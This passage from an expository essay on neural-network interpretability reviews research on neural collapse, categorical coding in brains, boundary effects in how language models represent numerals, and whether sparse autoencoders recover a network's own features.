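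It is also unclear how far collapse extends beyond a network's training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a network that collapsed on the training images of CIFAR-10 but not on new ones, and several settings in which more collapse went with worse performance on new data. Yang and colleagues mention another study that did find collapse on new images. If collapse holds only for the training images, the network has memorised a sorting of those images rather than learned a category it can apply to others.

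### Collapse in language models

A language model also classifies texts, by predicting which token in its vocabulary comes next. The classes are "texts followed by *the*", "texts followed by *bridge*" and so on. Full collapse would erase every other difference between texts, including their topic.

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) explain why this is unlikely. Equal angles between C classes need at least C − 1 dimensions, but a language model's vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions in its representations. Some tokens are also much more common than others. Training stops long before the model predicts every token correctly, which would be impossible anyway because the same text can continue in different ways. For example, over half the sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, begin with "Once upon a time", and only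 three-quarters of those continue with a comma.

Wu and Papyan trained language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on these stories. Larger models and longer training brought the activations for the same next token closer together, relative to the distances between classes. The class averages also spread out more evenly, and the models' predictions agreed more often with the nearest class average. But none of the models collapsed completely, and the class averages did not line up with the output weights as they do in image networks. The trend may not continue in commercial models, which are far larger.

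Collapse theory also makes it puzzling that language models learn meaning. Most long texts occur only once in the training data, so each has only one correct next token. According to the theory, this training should push a network towards activations that reflect only that token. Yet language models represent similarities between texts with different continuations. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this puzzle in three artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*.

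In the simplest language, an input consists of a serial number, a shade and a variant of a shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The correct output is a single token, in this case RED_CIRCLE. Nothing in the training procedure indicates that RED_CIRCLE is more closely related to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR. Yet after 30 passes through the 800 examples, the activations for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue stars. By 10,000 passes, the classes in the bigger networks were nearly the same distance apart. In the two more complicated languages, which had simple grammars, the grouping also appeared early and then faded, although some of it remained at the end.

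A much simpler network, which only adds together one list of numbers per input token and rescales the total to a fixed length, also grouped inputs by shared properties before it collapsed. When Zhao and colleagues left out the rescaling, the grouping was permanent. A small design detail can therefore determine whether a network ends with overlapping similarities or separate classes.

In the experiments on merged and split image classes, clusters that reflected the inputs also appeared before clusters that reflected the training labels. Large language models may never reach the later stage, because they typically see most of their training text only once, while these small networks saw the same examples thousands of times. The results also depend on the layer. Zhao and colleagues found that the equal spacing was strongest near the output, while earlier layers could still group inputs by colour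 and shape.

### Categories without training labels

Image networks can also learn without training labels. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) studied a method that trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same photograph. A second part of the loss keeps the activations varied, because the network could otherwise satisfy the first part by giving every photograph the same activation. They trained the network on photographs that people had sorted into 100 classes, but didn't give it the class labels.

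After training, the researchers assigned each activation to the nearest class average. When each class consisted of altered copies of one photograph, the assignment was correct nearly every time. When the classes were the 100 kinds of object, it was correct about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. The network had therefore grouped trout with trout to some extent without being given labels, but the division was far from sharp. The grouping was stronger later in training and in deeper layers, and it matched the kinds of object better than it matched random groupings of the same photographs.

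A weakness of this test, which Ben-Shaul and colleagues point out, is that several ways of sorting the same images can pass it. The network grouped images by narrow classes, such as trout and shark, and also by broader ones, such as fish. Collapse is more selective, because if all fish had the same activation, it would be impossible to distinguish trout from sharks by their activations. Without full collapse, a researcher who tests only for "fish" and finds it may conclude that this is how the network divides the images, when it divides them just as well in several other ways.

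In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) tried to find when subjects such as physics and law appear in a language model. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They trained an SAE on the activations that thousands of exam questions produced in the finished 12-billion-parameter model, and kept the units whose labels passed an automatic check. Then they counted how many of these units became active when they applied the SAE to activations from earlier copies of the model.

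Fewer than 3 per cent of the units were active during the first 1,000 training steps, and more than 99 per cent were active by the end, at step 143,000. The largest rise, of 56 percentage points, came between steps 30,000 and 40,000. Among finished models of different sizes, fewer than 5 per cent of the units were active in those below 200 million parameters, and about 95 per cent were active in the one with 410 million.

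These steps may not be when the categories formed, because the dictionary came from the finished model. If a "physics" unit is inactive at step 10,000, the model may have no such category yet, or it may represent physics along a direction it later stopped using. The share of active units fell by 32 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, which Sawmya and colleagues think may reflect this kind of reorganisation. Their SAE also allowed only one active unit per question, so it would have sorted the questions into separate groups even if the activations had varied smoothly from one subject to the next.

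### Whether neurons fall into groups

When neuroscientists ask whether a representation is "categorical", they want to know whether the neurons, rather than the inputs, fall into groups. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) separates this from the question of what a single neuron responds to. A neuron has *mixed selectivity* if its activity depends on a combination of variables. A population has *categorical encoding* if its neurons encode a limited set of variables or combinations, and is *category-free* if the combinations vary continuously from neuron to neuron.

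Take pictures that vary in orientation (*o*) and contrast (*c*). The table shows what four neurons might respond to in three invented populations.

| Population | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and categorical | *o* | *o* | *c* | *c* |
| Mixed and categorical | *o* + *c* | *o* + *c* | *o* − *c* | *o* − *c* |
| Mixed and category-free | 0.9*o* + 0.4*c* | 0.5*o* + 0.9*c* | −0.3*o* + *c* | −0.8*o* + 0.6*c* |

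In a real population, four neurons would be too few to distinguish a category-free code from a categorical one, but the pattern is the same with hundreds. All neurons in the middle row are mixed, yet they form two clear groups. In every row, a weighted sum of the neurons' responses recovers orientation and contrast exactly, so a probe cannot be used to distinguish the populations.

Orientation and contrast are also graded in every row. A population can be categorical in the neuroscientists' sense even if there are no boundaries in what it represents. The neuroscientists' question is whether a representation is undivided at the level of its neurons.

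*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes two ways of reading a table of recordings with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition. Comparing columns shows how the population arranges the conditions, and comparing rows shows whether neurons form groups. Rotating the axes of the space preserves the distances between conditions but can make the groups of neurons disappear. The same methods work on artificial networks, but in layers where individual neurons have no special status, groups of neurons mean little, and one would have to look for groups among directions instead.

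The evidence from brains is mixed. Onken and colleagues cite work by Raposo and colleagues, who found a category-free population in the posterior parietal cortex of rats, and similar findings from the lateral prefrontal cortex. *The geometry of cognition*, a 2026 review by Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, adds experiments in which animals judged vibrations on the skin. In an area of cortex that handles touch, the population represented the stimulus faithfully along some directions and more categorically along others, nearly perpendicular to the first. The individual neurons formed a continuum. The premotor cortex gave a similar result during a sorting task. A brain area can therefore carry a readable category without a separate class of neurons for it.

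Bayones and colleagues warn that the method used to display these neurons, which reduces many dimensions to a few, can make separate groups look continuous. They report that the result held across different settings of the method.

Onken and colleagues found the opposite in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in choices. They analysed 1,008 neurons from two monkeys that chose between different amounts of two juices. They treated each neuron's responses across nine or ten kinds of trial as a point in space, and searched for clusters before deciding what the neurons might encode. The clusters matched variables such as the value of each juice on offer, the value of the chosen juice, and which juice the monkey chose. Shuffling the responses within each kind of trial destroyed the clusters.

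They also applied Raposo's method, which measures the angles between each neuron and its nearest neighbours and compares them with the angles in random data. A score of 0 means no more clustering than chance, and the orbitofrontal neurons scored 0.67. This is strong evidence of structure, but a single cloud of neurons stretched in one direction would also differ from random data. Ostojic and Fusi therefore treat such a score as a reason to look for groups with a further analysis. The number of groups was less certain than their existence. The clusters agreed best with a set of two variables, although earlier studies of this area had settled on four.

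Blanchard and colleagues had concluded that the same brain area was category-free. Onken and colleagues reply that Blanchard's team measured each neuron's response to only two variables, chosen in advance. Groups that are separate in the full space can overlap when projected onto the wrong axes. A researcher who projects a language model's activations onto a few chosen directions could make the same mistake, seeing a smooth spread and missing a division that lies along other directions.

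### The step from 9 to 10

Psychologists have tested for warping since experiments on speech sounds published in 1957. Listeners hear sounds that change in small equal steps from one consonant to another, and they can more easily tell two sounds apart when the boundary between the consonants falls between those sounds. This effect is called categorical perception. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) looks for an equivalent in how language models represent numerals, with a possible boundary where the number of digits changes.

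Cacioli tested six models with between 3.8 and 9.2 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 trained to follow instructions, and the sixth was Llama 3 before that training. Each number from 4 to 20 appeared in four sentences of the kind "Approximately 9 cases were observed". Cacioli averaged the activations for each number at each layer and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. The next step was to see which of five theoretical sets of distances put the pairs in the most similar order:

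- the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, which makes 4 and 5 further apart than 14 and 15
- the same, plus 1 if the numbers lie on opposite sides of the boundary
- the difference between the logarithms, multiplied by a fixed factor if the numbers lie on opposite sides
- 0 for numbers on the same side and 1 for numbers on opposite sides
- the ordinary difference between the numbers

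The main comparison was between the first two. For the numbers around 10, they give these distances:

| Pair | Without the boundary term | With the boundary term |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | ln(9/8) = 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 9 and 10 | ln(10/9) = 0.105 | 1.105 |

Without the boundary term, 9 is slightly closer to 10 than to 8. With it, 9 is further from 10 than from 4, which is 0.811 away. The term makes every pair that straddles the boundary further apart than every pair that doesn't. Since the comparison uses only the order of the distances, any term above about 0.71 would fit equally well, so the comparison can detect a large jump but can't measure its size.

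The table shows how much the boundary term improved the average correlation with the real distances. The test at 100 used numbers from 70 to 130. The test at 150, where the number of digits doesn't change, was a control. The last column is for temperatures, with a boundary between cold and hot.

| Model | At 10 | At 100 | At 150 (control) | Cold/hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | +0.023 | +0.319 | +0.017 | −0.062 |
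| Mistral | +0.060 | +0.268 | +0.042 | −0.038 |
| Gemma 2 | +0.063 | +0.279 | +0.016 | −0.027 |
| Qwen2.5 | +0.035 | +0.162 | +0.012 | −0.009 |
| Phi-3.5 | +0.087 | +0.476 | +0.012 | −0.039 |
| Llama 3, base version | +0.032 | +0.305 | +0.016 | −0.069 |

In all six models, adding the boundary term at either 10 or 100 improved the fit at every layer that Cacioli designated as primary (15 to 23 layers per model). Adding it at 15, another control position, made the fit worse in every model.

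The small gains at 150 are a problem because there is no boundary there. Cacioli suggests that they may be an after-effect of the boundary at 100, and calls them negligible. They are negligible compared with the gains at 100, but Llama 3 gained almost as much at 150 as at 10. A more direct measurement gives better support for a jump at 10. The step from 9 to 10 was between 1.42 and 2.29 times as long as the average of the other steps, depending on the model. At 15, the same ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07.

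The gains are much larger at 100, but the fit there was poorer to begin with. Mistral's best correlation with the boundary term was 0.929 at 10 and 0.323 at 100.

Around 10, the purely logarithmic distances already reached correlations between 0.600 and 0.927, so the models kept much of the ordering of the numbers by size. The representation is warped at the boundary but still graded on either side of it, which falls short of collapse.

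### Whether the models use the boundary

Cacioli also asked the models which of two numbers was larger. In five of the six, the gap between the scores for the two possible answers was wider when the numbers were on opposite sides of 10 than when they were equally far apart on the same side. To test for a causal link, Cacioli trained a probe on one model, the instruction-trained Llama 3, to separate numbers below 10 from the rest, then steered the model's activations along the probe's direction.

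At layer 5, steering widened the gap between the scores by 0.621, and at layer 8 it narrowed the gap by 0.242. Steering along random directions changed the gap by less than 0.01. At the layers tested from 16 to 27, where the jump in the distances is clearest, steering changed the gap by only 0.010 to 0.058, so the most visible division had little influence on this decision. The effect at the early layers is hard to attribute to a category, because a direction that separates the numbers 4 to 9 from 10 to 20 also runs from smaller to larger numbers. Steering along it may only have changed the magnitude being represented.

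A model's geometry can apparently have a jump that doesn't show up in its answers. When Cacioli asked whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma's answer switched exactly at 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12. The answers from Llama 3, Mistral and Phi didn't switch there, although their geometry had the same kind of jump. Cacioli concludes that warping doesn't require explicit knowledge of the category. But these models may have failed because of how the test worked. Mistral mostly chose an answer by its position in the list, and Phi did no better than chance even when asked which of two numbers was larger. Llama 3 and Mistral compared numbers almost perfectly, so it would be surprising if they had no way to tell one digit from two.

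### Written form or concept

Cacioli attributes the jump to the written form of the numbers. The numeral gets longer from 9 to 10, and for most of these models it also takes more tokens. Neither the length nor the token count changes between 21 and 23 degrees, although people might call one cold and the other hot. The boundary term made the fit for temperatures worse in all six models, which suggests that having words for two categories isn't enough to produce a large jump.

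In another control, Cacioli replaced the numbers with 17 invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the models were told the order of the words, the boundary term improved the fit by 0.004 to 0.017, even though nothing in the order marked a boundary. Cacioli interprets this as a faint version of the same effect. It could equally show how large a gain the method produces when there is no category.

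The temperature comparison is weaker than it looks, because people don't agree on where cold ends and hot begins. Cacioli acknowledges this and suggests testing sharper distinctions, such as singular and plural. If a sharp distinction in meaning produced a jump without any change in written form, format could no longer fully explain the jumps.

Llama 3 doesn't fit the simplest version of that explanation, because it receives "9" and "10" as one token each, and a token's ID doesn't indicate how many digits it stands for. Its jump must come from what it learned about how the two numerals occur in text. One-digit and two-digit numbers appear in different contexts, for example in ages, dates and prices, and a model could learn this without having a concept of a two-digit number.

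A unit that fired for the numbers from 10 to 99 would probably be labeled "two-digit numbers". That label would match when the unit fires, but the model might be sorting quantities, strings of digits, or the kinds of sentence that contain such numbers. Testing the unit on numbers written as words would help separate these possibilities. "Nine" and "ten" contain no digits, so a jump in the unit's activation between them would be hard to explain by the length of the numeral.

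## The case that networks have definite features of their own

A jump between 9 and 10 shows only that a network divides one range of inputs in one place. Many interpretability researchers hold a much broader view, that a network has a definite stock of features whether or not anyone ever labels them. The case for this view rests on four premises:

- Each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list.
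- Only one such list fits the network.
- Sparse autoencoders can find it.
- The directions on it stand for concepts.

If all four hold, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is right or wrong in the same way as a chemist's analysis of a compound. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the fullest defence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sums of directions, prove that the list is unique under certain conditions, and test three predictions about what SAEs should find.

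### The postulate and the theorem

The postulate is

f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that a model produces for a text x, A holds M directions, and z(x) gives the strength of each direction for that text. Strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any text. Peng and colleagues call M the dictionary size and K the description length.

The activation alone must also be enough to work out the strengths. Peng and colleagues therefore require that A never shrinks a list with up to 2K non-zero entries by more than a fixed factor. The difference between two different sets of K strengths has at most 2K non-zero entries, so A can't turn it into zero, and the two sets can't give the same activation. In the earlier example of bridges, French and code, the three directions spaced around a circle don't meet the requirement once two properties can occur together,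 because equal amounts of all three cancel out.

The texts must also be varied enough, a condition called K-richness. For any K features, there must be texts in which no other features are active, and the strengths of the K features must vary freely across these texts. More exactly, for any finite list of equations such as "the first feature is twice as strong as the second", at least one of these texts must satisfy none of them.

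Suppose a rival dictionary meets the same requirement as A and reproduces every activation exactly. According to the theorem, its description length can't be below K. If it has the same size and description length as A, it is the same dictionary in a different order. If it is smaller, it needs at least 2K directions for some text. For instance, if A had 100,000 directions and no text needed more than 50, a dictionary of 99,999 would need at least 100 for some text.

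Because the texts are so varied, any K of the original directions must lie in the space that some K′ rival directions span, where K′ is the rival's description length. If K′ is less than 2K, the proof can therefore pair each original direction with a different rival direction, so the rival can't have fewer directions. The theorem still allows rivals with more directions, or with the same number and somewhat longer descriptions.

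### "Sidewalktree"

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a game of inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from the window every day could coin the word "sidewalktree". They would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree by itself. This vocabulary is as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but it takes two words to describe a lone tree instead of one. Describing a lone sidewalk would require a third word, "notree".

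| Scene | With "tree" and "sidewalk" | With "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" |
|---|---|---|
| Tree beside a sidewalk | 2 words | 1 word |
| Tree alone | 1 word | 2 words |
| Sidewalk alone | 1 word | impossible |

The ordinary vocabulary does better here partly because description length is the largest number of words that any scene needs, not the average. Suppose the tree and sidewalk appear together on 95 days out of 100, and the tree appears alone on the other five. Describing all 100 days takes 195 words with the ordinary vocabulary and 105 with the "sidewalktree" vocabulary. An SAE trained with a penalty on the total strength of its entries, as Anthropic's was, could easily end up with the "sidewalktree" vocabulary.

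The theorem also leaves out any vocabulary that contains "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree" together. The last is the sum of the other two, so there would be two ways to describe the same scene, which violates the requirement on A. Yet an SAE can learn such a vocabulary, as in the earlier case of "bridges in French".

### What a small dictionary should find

Nobody knows how many features a network has, and it may have far more than any SAE has entries. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. A dictionary with only *m* entries should still closely match the most common atomic features, provided its description length is right and no two features always occur together. The guarantee covers every feature whose probability of being active is at least C × T(*m*), where C is a constant and T(*m*) is the sum of the probabilities of all features rarer than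 the *m*-th most common.

This guarantee is rather weak. If a feature's probability falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of *m*, so quadrupling the dictionary's size roughly doubles that number. In simulations, Peng and colleagues' SAEs found far more features than were guaranteed.

The directions are no longer unique when features form a hierarchy, as "bird" and "animal" do because a text about a bird is always about an animal. One can subtract some of the "animal" direction from the "bird" direction and make up for it by raising the strength of "animal" whenever "bird" is active. The activation stays the same, and so do the texts on which each feature is active.

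If networks have definite features of their own, many entries in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Two dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that occur often in both sets of texts. A large enough dictionary should contain broad features along with the narrower ones that fall under them.

### The tests

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which other programs can use to find related texts. The SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, and the team trained them with about 90 million texts. They counted two entries as a match if the angle between their directions was at most about 46 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.7). This threshold is loose, but unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always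 close to 90 degrees apart.

The table shows the share of entries that had a match in every larger dictionary. For Gemini, it also shows the share with a match in a dictionary of the same size trained from a different random starting point.

| Dictionary size | Gemini, all larger sizes | Nemotron, all larger sizes | Gemini, same size, new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
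| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70 per cent of the entries at size 4,096 reappeared in all five larger dictionaries. Common entries were more likely to reappear than rare ones, especially in the larger dictionaries, as the theory predicts. At size 32,768, however, merely restarting the training left nearly half the entries without a match. The limit on active entries per text also affected the results. It rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128, and when the researchers gave the 4,096-entry dictionaries the higher limit, the shares that reappeared fell to 59 and 64 per cent. The theory predicts that "many" entries will persist but gives no figure, so it is hard to know what result would have refuted it.

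To compare training data, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on five collections of text. One pair split the datasets by whether they were built from Wikipedia, and another pair split them at random. Between 26 and 59 per cent of entries matched across collections. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, and the median was 1 per cent.

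This is good evidence that SAEs find something more stable than the overall spread of the data, but weaker evidence for atomic features. If texts simply form dense clusters by topic, other clustering methods might also find many of the same clusters in both collections.

Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction on three hierarchies: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the entry and threshold that best picked out its members in half the data, then scored that pair on the other half. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of members found. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

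Some broad features disappeared as the dictionaries grew, then returned at larger sizes. The smallest Gemini dictionary had an entry that fired on most words beginning with "a". At size 2,048, the nearest equivalent fired on only 24 per cent of words beginning with "ab" and 39 per cent of those beginning with "as", and other entries covered these groups. At size 131,072, a general "a" entry appeared again and fired on at least 93 per cent of the words in each group that the researchers list.

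They explain this with "molecules", their term for mixtures of atomic features. If a dictionary has room for only one entry about pets, that entry will mix "pet" with a little "dog" and a little "cat". With room for two, the best entries are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so neither fires for all pets. With room for three, "pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have a separate entry.

But the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many entries per text as the largest ones. The general "a" entry may therefore have returned because of the higher limit on entries per text rather than the larger dictionary size.

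Templeton and colleagues found units for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco in directions close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge unit. Peng and colleagues interpret such clusters as molecules that share an atomic feature for the region, and predict that an SAE with a less strict penalty would separate out that feature. If they are right, "Golden Gate Bridge" may describe the texts on which the unit fires most strongly without naming one of the network's own features.

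The city test also shows how a category can depend on the question. No dictionary of any size could reliably detect a city's continent until the researchers introduced that category by adding a question about which continent the city was in.

### Definite features with graded strengths

Even if the atomic theory is correct, its features need not be categories. The theorem is about the list of directions, so it is relevant to whether a representation is undivided, but it doesn't locate a boundary between texts that have a feature and texts that don't.

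The theorem requires feature strengths to vary. If every feature were either on or off, any K features would have only a finite number of combinations of strengths, and K-richness would fail whenever K is more than 1. The recovery principle requires even more variation, because it assumes that the strengths of active features are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, including values arbitrarily close to 0. A network could therefore have a bridge feature that does not depend on the choice of tool, yet shows no jump in strength between texts that are faintly about the bridge and texts that are not about it.

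The conditions are also idealised. A real model has a limited vocabulary and input length, so it can receive only finitely many texts, and no finite set of texts is K-rich when K is more than 1. The exact theorem therefore does not apply to any real model, but the theory may still be useful, just as geometry is useful even though no real line is perfectly straight.

The choice of embedding models matters more, because their final output is the list of numbers itself and no later layers respond to its features. The tests can therefore show that a sparse description is stable, but not that a network treats the members of a class alike. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next.

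### Animals, birds and fish

Other evidence comes from how directions are arranged. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the linear representation hypothesis to categories such as "animal". They estimated vectors in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into broader and narrower categories.

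"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" reports that a narrower category's vector is roughly the broader category's vector plus a perpendicular addition. In an invented example, "animal" is (1, 0), "bird" is (1, 1) and "fish" is (1, −1). The difference between "bird" and "animal" is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal". Changing a bird into a fish changes only the second number, so the first, which measures "animal", stays at 1. Simple categories also form regular shapes called simplices, such as a triangle for three alternatives or a tetrahedron for four.

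*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, reports that such perpendicular directions and shapes are almost universal and turn up even where none should exist. To see how this could happen, suppose the unrelated words "owl", "spoon", "Tuesday" and "jazz" have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the average of "owl" and "spoon" is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference between these averages is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to the average of all four. The words pass the test for a hierarchy merely because one group contains the other.

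A stronger case for a real hierarchy comes from Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They found that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and that this tendency falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. Their fitted formula for a small tree of organisms is

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

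where d is the number of steps. This is enough to predict the main ways in which word vectors should differ. Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The formula gives a strength of about 2.7 to the contrast between the plant and animal branches, but only 1.8 to flower against tree and to bird against fish. The broadest division is therefore the most prominent.

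Nava and Wyart confirmed this order, from broad to narrow, on many 15-word trees. It appeared in word2vec, a simple system that learns one vector per word from the words around it, and in the word vectors in Gemma 2B's output layer. Both matched the prediction far better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words. Vectors built from the formula alone also reproduced the nearly perpendicular additions that Park and colleagues had found.

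The hierarchy is real, but a network can acquire it without a special mechanism for kinds and sub-kinds. Nava and Wyart also describe earlier work in which similar statistics arranged the months in a circle and cities in a map. Regular geometry can therefore come from graded relations as well as from categories.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) infers the hierarchy from the geometry. Its method places one category under another if the first extends far enough along the directions for the second's attributes. Measured against WordNet, it reached an F1 score of 77.1 out of 100 for animals in a LLaMA model, and did better than a method based on average vectors. The method scores inclusion by degree, so a researcher still has to choose a threshold.

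### Words and their positions

A simple sum of directions can't represent word order. If the activation for "cats chase dogs" were the sum of one direction for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation. Language models evidently distinguish such sentences. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. One of its co-authors is Smolensky, who also wrote about the subconceptual level.

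Their proposal concerns the structure of the activations, not how the network produces them. A sentence's activation should have the same structure as a sum of products, one for each word. Each word's product is the list of numbers you get by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the vector for its role. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, the products for "cats chase dogs" are (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 3), which add up to (2, 1, 1, 3). For "dogs chase cats" the total is (1, 2, 3, 1). Adding the two word vectors without their roles would give (3, 4) for both sentences.

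To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, ran short Python programs and transformed sentences in three ways. They replaced the model's activations for the input with the equations' output, then let it complete each task. With the best of five sets of roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its original accuracy on every task.

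The researchers could also edit one part of an activation. When they changed the 3 in "−2 + 3 × −4" to an 8, the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. In another test, they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tested smaller networks that manipulated lists of letters. They fitted the equations without any examples of certain pairings, such as C in third place. The equations still predicted most of these pairings far better than they could have if each pairing had its own unrelated direction. This suggests that the networks have reusable parts of the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. It also complicates the atomic theory, because an SAE could rebuild every activation correctly using separate entries for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but its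 list of entries would not show that the two share a part.

These results are among the best evidence that networks have definite structure. But the words were already separate symbols in the input, and the researchers chose the roles. McCoy and colleagues point out that an equation may succeed even if it distinguishes roles that the network doesn't.

McCoy and colleagues also studied how seven language models represent a whole sentence at its final full stop. For complex sentences, positional roles such as "second from the left and fifth from the right" fitted much better than grammatical roles. When GPT-OSS transformed sentences, however, grammatical roles such as "adjective of the object" fitted best. Grammatical labels would therefore probably be right for the representations GPT-OSS used in that task, but not for those of complex sentences at the full stop.

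### Features that are not human concepts

The strong feature hypothesis is the view that everything a network represents has its own direction, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. The atomic theory doesn't support the claim about meaning, because its proof would work equally well if half the atomic features made no sense to anyone.

Some useful features might make no sense on their own. Suppose a network adds numbers column by column and has a direction for "carry the one". The direction would be active for 27 + 15 and 48 + 36 but not for 21 + 15. Someone who didn't know the procedure and read only the examples that activate it most strongly might label it "addition" or "two-digit numbers". The feature would be definite and its role simple, but that role would be hard to see from the examples alone.

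A network may also be able to do something without having a feature for it. A pocket calculator gives the same answer for 3 × 7 and 7 × 3, but no part of it represents the rule that order doesn't matter. A complete list of features could leave out abilities of this kind.

Peng and colleagues find it remarkable that people can understand so many SAE features. They suggest that people and networks both need short descriptions, and that this need leads them to similar concepts. As evidence, they note that nearly all human languages have words for things like "river", "red" and "knee". They also found about 11,000 matching features in their largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, including ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. However, these are only about 8 per cent of the entries. Both models also learned from human-written text, so the shared concepts may have come from that text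 instead.

The features shown are also a selection. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features from one dictionary, then chose 64 pairs about food and music whose meaning was easy to see. Even among these, some labels fit poorly. OpenAI's Codex labelled one unit "Patty Loveless / Vince Gill", after two country singers, but the five examples printed for it concern Loveless, Pam Tillis, Suzy Bogguss and Kathy Mattea, and none mentions Gill. The unit may pick out a definite group of singers that has no ready name.

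One can believe that networks have their own categories without believing that these are the same as human ones. In *The Process of Categorical Clipping at the Core of the Genesis*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view for single neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They hold that each neuron creates its own category, made up of the tokens that activate it strongly enough. That category may or may not resemble one that people have.

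In categorical clipping, a neuron forms a new category from the activations of earlier neurons. It multiplies those activations by its weights and adds the results, so its total is highest for tokens that strongly activate the earlier neurons with the largest weights, or several earlier neurons at once. For example, suppose one earlier neuron has an activation of 3 for "river", 3 for "shore", 2 for "bank" and 0 for "loan", and another has 1, 0, 3 and 3. If both weights are 1, the totals are 4, 3, 5 and 3. If a token needs a total above 3.5 to belong to the new category, the category contains only "river" and "bank".

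With a cut-off of 2.5, however, the category would contain all four tokens. Pichat and colleagues define a category by "sufficient" activation, so every neuron that responds more to some tokens than to others has a category by definition, even if its response is entirely graded. Their account explains how a neuron can come to favour an unfamiliar mixture of tokens, but not why the cut-off should be at one level of activation rather than another.

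Yang and colleagues' network formed clusters for randomly split classes, which is better evidence that a network can have a category that no person has. But people had imposed that division through the training labels. To find a category that a language model had formed on its own, a researcher would need a unit that reappears in different dictionaries, and later layers that treat the category's members alike and everything else differently. If people then failed to find a description that predicted new members, the category would be a good candidate for one that the network has and people don't.

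## The case that the division depends on the tool

If a network has units of its own, different sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on it should find the same ones, but they often don't. The SAEs may be poor tools, or the representation may be undivided, in which case each SAE imposes its own boundaries.

### The same data with a different start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only their random initialization.

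The entries of a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each entry with one in the other dictionary so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They ran it twice, once on the directions that rebuild the activation and once on the weights that determine how strongly each entry fires. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

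Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for one layer of Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their entries. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, an average of about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

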